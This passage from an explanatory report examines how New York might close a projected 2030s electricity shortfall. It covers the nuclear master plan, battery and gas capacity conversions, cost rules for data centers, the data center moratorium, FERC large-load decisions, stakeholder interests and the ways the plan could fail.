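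The plan recommends using federal investment, developing suppliers and a workforce, finding sites and willing communities, and adapting the regulatory process. Some recommendations now go to state regulators, and the state will hold a public webinar on January 13, 2027. World Nuclear News' *New York unveils advanced nuclear master plan* (2026) describes the plan as a roadmap toward the 5,000 MW target, but the state is still far from having a construction schedule.

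The reactors would arrive too late for the first shortfalls, since the state's own modeling has the first reactor starting years after the gap begins (*New York’s nuclear plan faces a timing gap*, 2026). The same article raised the question of who would carry the construction costs and risks. A private developer may not build without a guaranteed price. If customers carry the costs and risks instead, they could pay for years before the reactors produce any power.

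Oswego County, on Lake Ontario, has three of the state's four working reactors and has expressed interest in hosting more. But the announcement did not select a site there, according to Oswego County Today's *New York Completes Advanced Nuclear Master Plan* (2026).

A new reactor's location would affect how much it helped. Oswego is in the central zone, where each added megawatt does less to close the 2036 gap. A reactor there would also do little for New York City's deficit unless new lines could carry more power into the city.

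If the state completes the plan, the 5,000 MW of reactors would more than cover a need of 1,850 MW. They could eventually replace old gas plants and supply new customers through the winter. Until then, New York needs other ways to close the gap in the 2030s.

### Converting 1,850 MW into real plants

In its capacity market, NYISO uses capacity accreditation factors to estimate how much each type of resource contributes to reliability. It updates the factors every year, and they differ by technology and location. A factor of 60 percent means that 100 MW of a resource counts as 60 MW.

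Dividing the need by the factor gives a rough conversion. The factors here are illustrative round numbers, not NYISO's current values.

| Technology | Illustrative factor | Capacity needed for 1,850 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant with secure winter fuel | 90% | about 2,060 MW |
| Four-hour battery | 60% | about 3,080 MW |

The batteries would store about 12,300 megawatt-hours. If their factor were 50 percent, the state would need 3,700 MW of them.

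The conversion uses a factor that measures the value of adding a small amount of capacity to the current grid, but 3,000 MW of batteries would change the grid. The first batteries would cover many of the short shortages and leave the longer ones, so each additional battery would help less. NYISO might also lower the factor by 2036 as winter risk grows. The table also assumes that the capacity is spread across the state in proportion to demand.

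The annual average can be especially misleading for New York City, which is forecast to be short of power for 15 hours in a row on the peak day in 2036. In one of NYISO's cases for 2030, the city's average shortage was about three quarters of its shortage in the worst hour. If the pattern is similar in 2036, the city would lack roughly 20,600 megawatt-hours over the 15 hours. Supplying that with four-hour batteries alone would take about 5,200 MW of them.

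Recharging them in the remaining nine hours would require almost 2,300 MW of spare power, even before energy losses. The city may not have that much on a hot night, so batteries would work better alongside plants or lines that can provide power all day.

Combining measures could also make the statewide shortfall easier to close. If data centers provided the 1,000 MW of relief in NYISO's flexible scenario, covering the remaining 850 MW would take about 940 MW of gas or 1,420 MW of batteries, using the same factors. The battery figure is probably too low, because flexible data centers and batteries would both cover short shortages but not long ones.

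### Making data centers pay their own costs

The state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, is reviewing how large customers connect to the grid. One aim is to make them pay the costs they impose, according to *When data centers use power could shape New York’s grid shortfall*. Some of these costs are easier to charge to them than others.

The easier part is equipment that serves one site. Suppose a utility builds a $200 million substation for a 300 MW data center and spreads the cost evenly over 40 years. If the data center closes after five years, it will have paid only $25 million, and other customers will have to pay the remaining $175 million, before interest. The commission could avoid this by requiring the developer to pay in advance, provide a financial guarantee or sign a contract with an exit fee.

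The cost of making capacity scarcer is harder to assign. When a large customer raises demand, the price of capacity can go up for everyone who buys it, so a data center could pay for all the power lines to its site and still raise its neighbors' bills.

New York could require each new data center to build or pay for enough supply to match its demand. With the illustrative factors above, a 300 MW data center would need about 330 MW of gas or 500 MW of batteries. The rule would have to require new supply, because a contract with an existing plant would not add any capacity to the state.

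### The moratorium and local restrictions

New York had a moratorium on data centers in effect by July 2026. Burns (2026), in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*, reported that lawmakers had set aside a related bill while the moratorium lasted. The bill would require large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. It could also affect existing sites, including those that use a lot of water for cooling.

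Buying renewable electricity would not necessarily reduce the shortfall. A data center can buy enough solar energy to meet an annual target and still draw power from the grid on a winter night. A rule aimed at reliability would have to require more supply or lower demand during the hours of greatest risk.

A temporary moratorium would also provide only limited help. In the earlier forecast that Modo Energy examined, demand from large loads grew by nearly 100 MW a year between 2030 and the mid-2030s. Delaying that growth by two years would reduce demand in 2033 by about 200 MW, almost as much as that year's gap. The effect would be smaller in 2036, because growth in that forecast had leveled off by then. The delay would give the state time to build supply, which it would still need.

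Local governments can impose their own restrictions, and some in the Finger Lakes have considered it. *When data centers use power could shape New York's grid shortfall* links to coverage of concerns there about gaps in the moratorium. Towns have good reason to care about noise, water and land, but they are poorly placed to solve a statewide shortage. If one town rejects a data center and the developer builds it in the next county, statewide demand stays the same.

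### Federal rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told grid operators in June 2026 to fix their rules for large loads. It stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash," according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte warned that the commission would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to address its concerns (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

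The commission then rejected most of a plan from PJM, the neighboring grid operator. PJM had wanted to cut power to large customers that lacked matching new generation. The commission found that this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*.

That decision makes it riskier for NYISO to rely on compulsory cuts under its own rules. The state's Public Service Commission may have clearer authority to set conditions for retail customers, and voluntary contracts could avoid much of the legal problem. New York has an advantage over PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states, because one state's regulators and lawmakers can set policy for almost the whole New York grid.

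In November, grid operators filed proposals with the federal commission. PJM proposed studying new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review. Others focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

PJM's idea could also help New York. When planners study a data center and a new power plant separately, they can miss a chance to put supply near demand. But connecting data centers faster without also speeding up supply would widen the gap.

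### What each side wants

Power producers want the state to keep more kinds of supply available. After NYISO's October 2025 forecast of local shortfalls, the head of their trade group said the state should look at "all possible resources," Smart Cities Dive reported. Each technology the state rules out does leave fewer projects that could be ready by 2033, but the producers would also profit from new plants and from keeping old ones open.

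Data center developers care most about getting power quickly, so some may pay for batteries or accept occasional power cuts in exchange for an earlier connection. A developer that already has a firm connection has much less reason to agree, so the state's bargaining position is strongest before a project connects.

Con Edison has two reasons to favor a new cable, because it has a duty to keep the grid reliable and it earns a regulated return on the equipment it builds. Regulators therefore need to compare the cable carefully with batteries and power plants inside the city. The cable would have some lasting value, because it could carry power from many different sources.

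Household customers would fare worst if they paid for a data center's share of the grid and still faced a shortage. Consumer advocates therefore have reason to support advance payments, exit fees and competition between solutions. But a rule that moves every risk onto developers could discourage the projects that keep the power supply reliable.

Towns' interests depend on what a developer wants to build. Some governments in the Finger Lakes see data centers as a burden, while Oswego County sees reactors as an opportunity. A state plan that pays host communities and lets them influence a project early would be more likely to succeed than one that treats their approval as a formality.

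### How the plan could fail

The simplest failure would be a project finishing late. If a line due in summer 2032 were two years late, New York City would be about 400 MW short in the first summer and, if its deficit grew evenly, about 760 MW short in the second. NYISO would then have to look for a temporary fix, probably keeping old plants open.

NYISO can also trigger a backstop too late even if it follows its rules. It checks each developer's estimate of how long a project will take, then sets the trigger date. If NYISO and the developer both expect a line to take four years and it takes six, a line ordered on the trigger date will be finished two years after the need begins. A market project could also cause a delay if it looks certain enough for NYISO to hold back the backstop, then loses its financing after the trigger date.

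The opposite failure is to build supply for customers who never arrive. If the state paid $150,000 a year for each of 1,000 unnecessary megawatts, it would spend $150 million a year. Spread over all the electricity New Yorkers use, that would add about $6 to the yearly bill of a household using 7 megawatt-hours a year. If only New York City paid, each household there would pay roughly three times as much.

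NYISO's proposed planning changes could increase this risk. Under the February draft, NYISO could declare a need if a serious and persistent problem appeared in more than one scenario, even if the base case passed. It would have to consider whether a single assumption caused the problem, an important check if that assumption was a surge in data centers. The change could also give developers an earlier start when several plausible forecasts showed the same problem.

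Preparing a project before committing to build it can reduce both risks. When NYISO selects another developer's line over the utility's backstop, the developer proposes the work it needs to do before the trigger date and estimates the cost. Design, permits and land can take years but usually cost much less than construction. The state can stop after these steps if the customers don't arrive, and if they do, some of the slowest work is already done.
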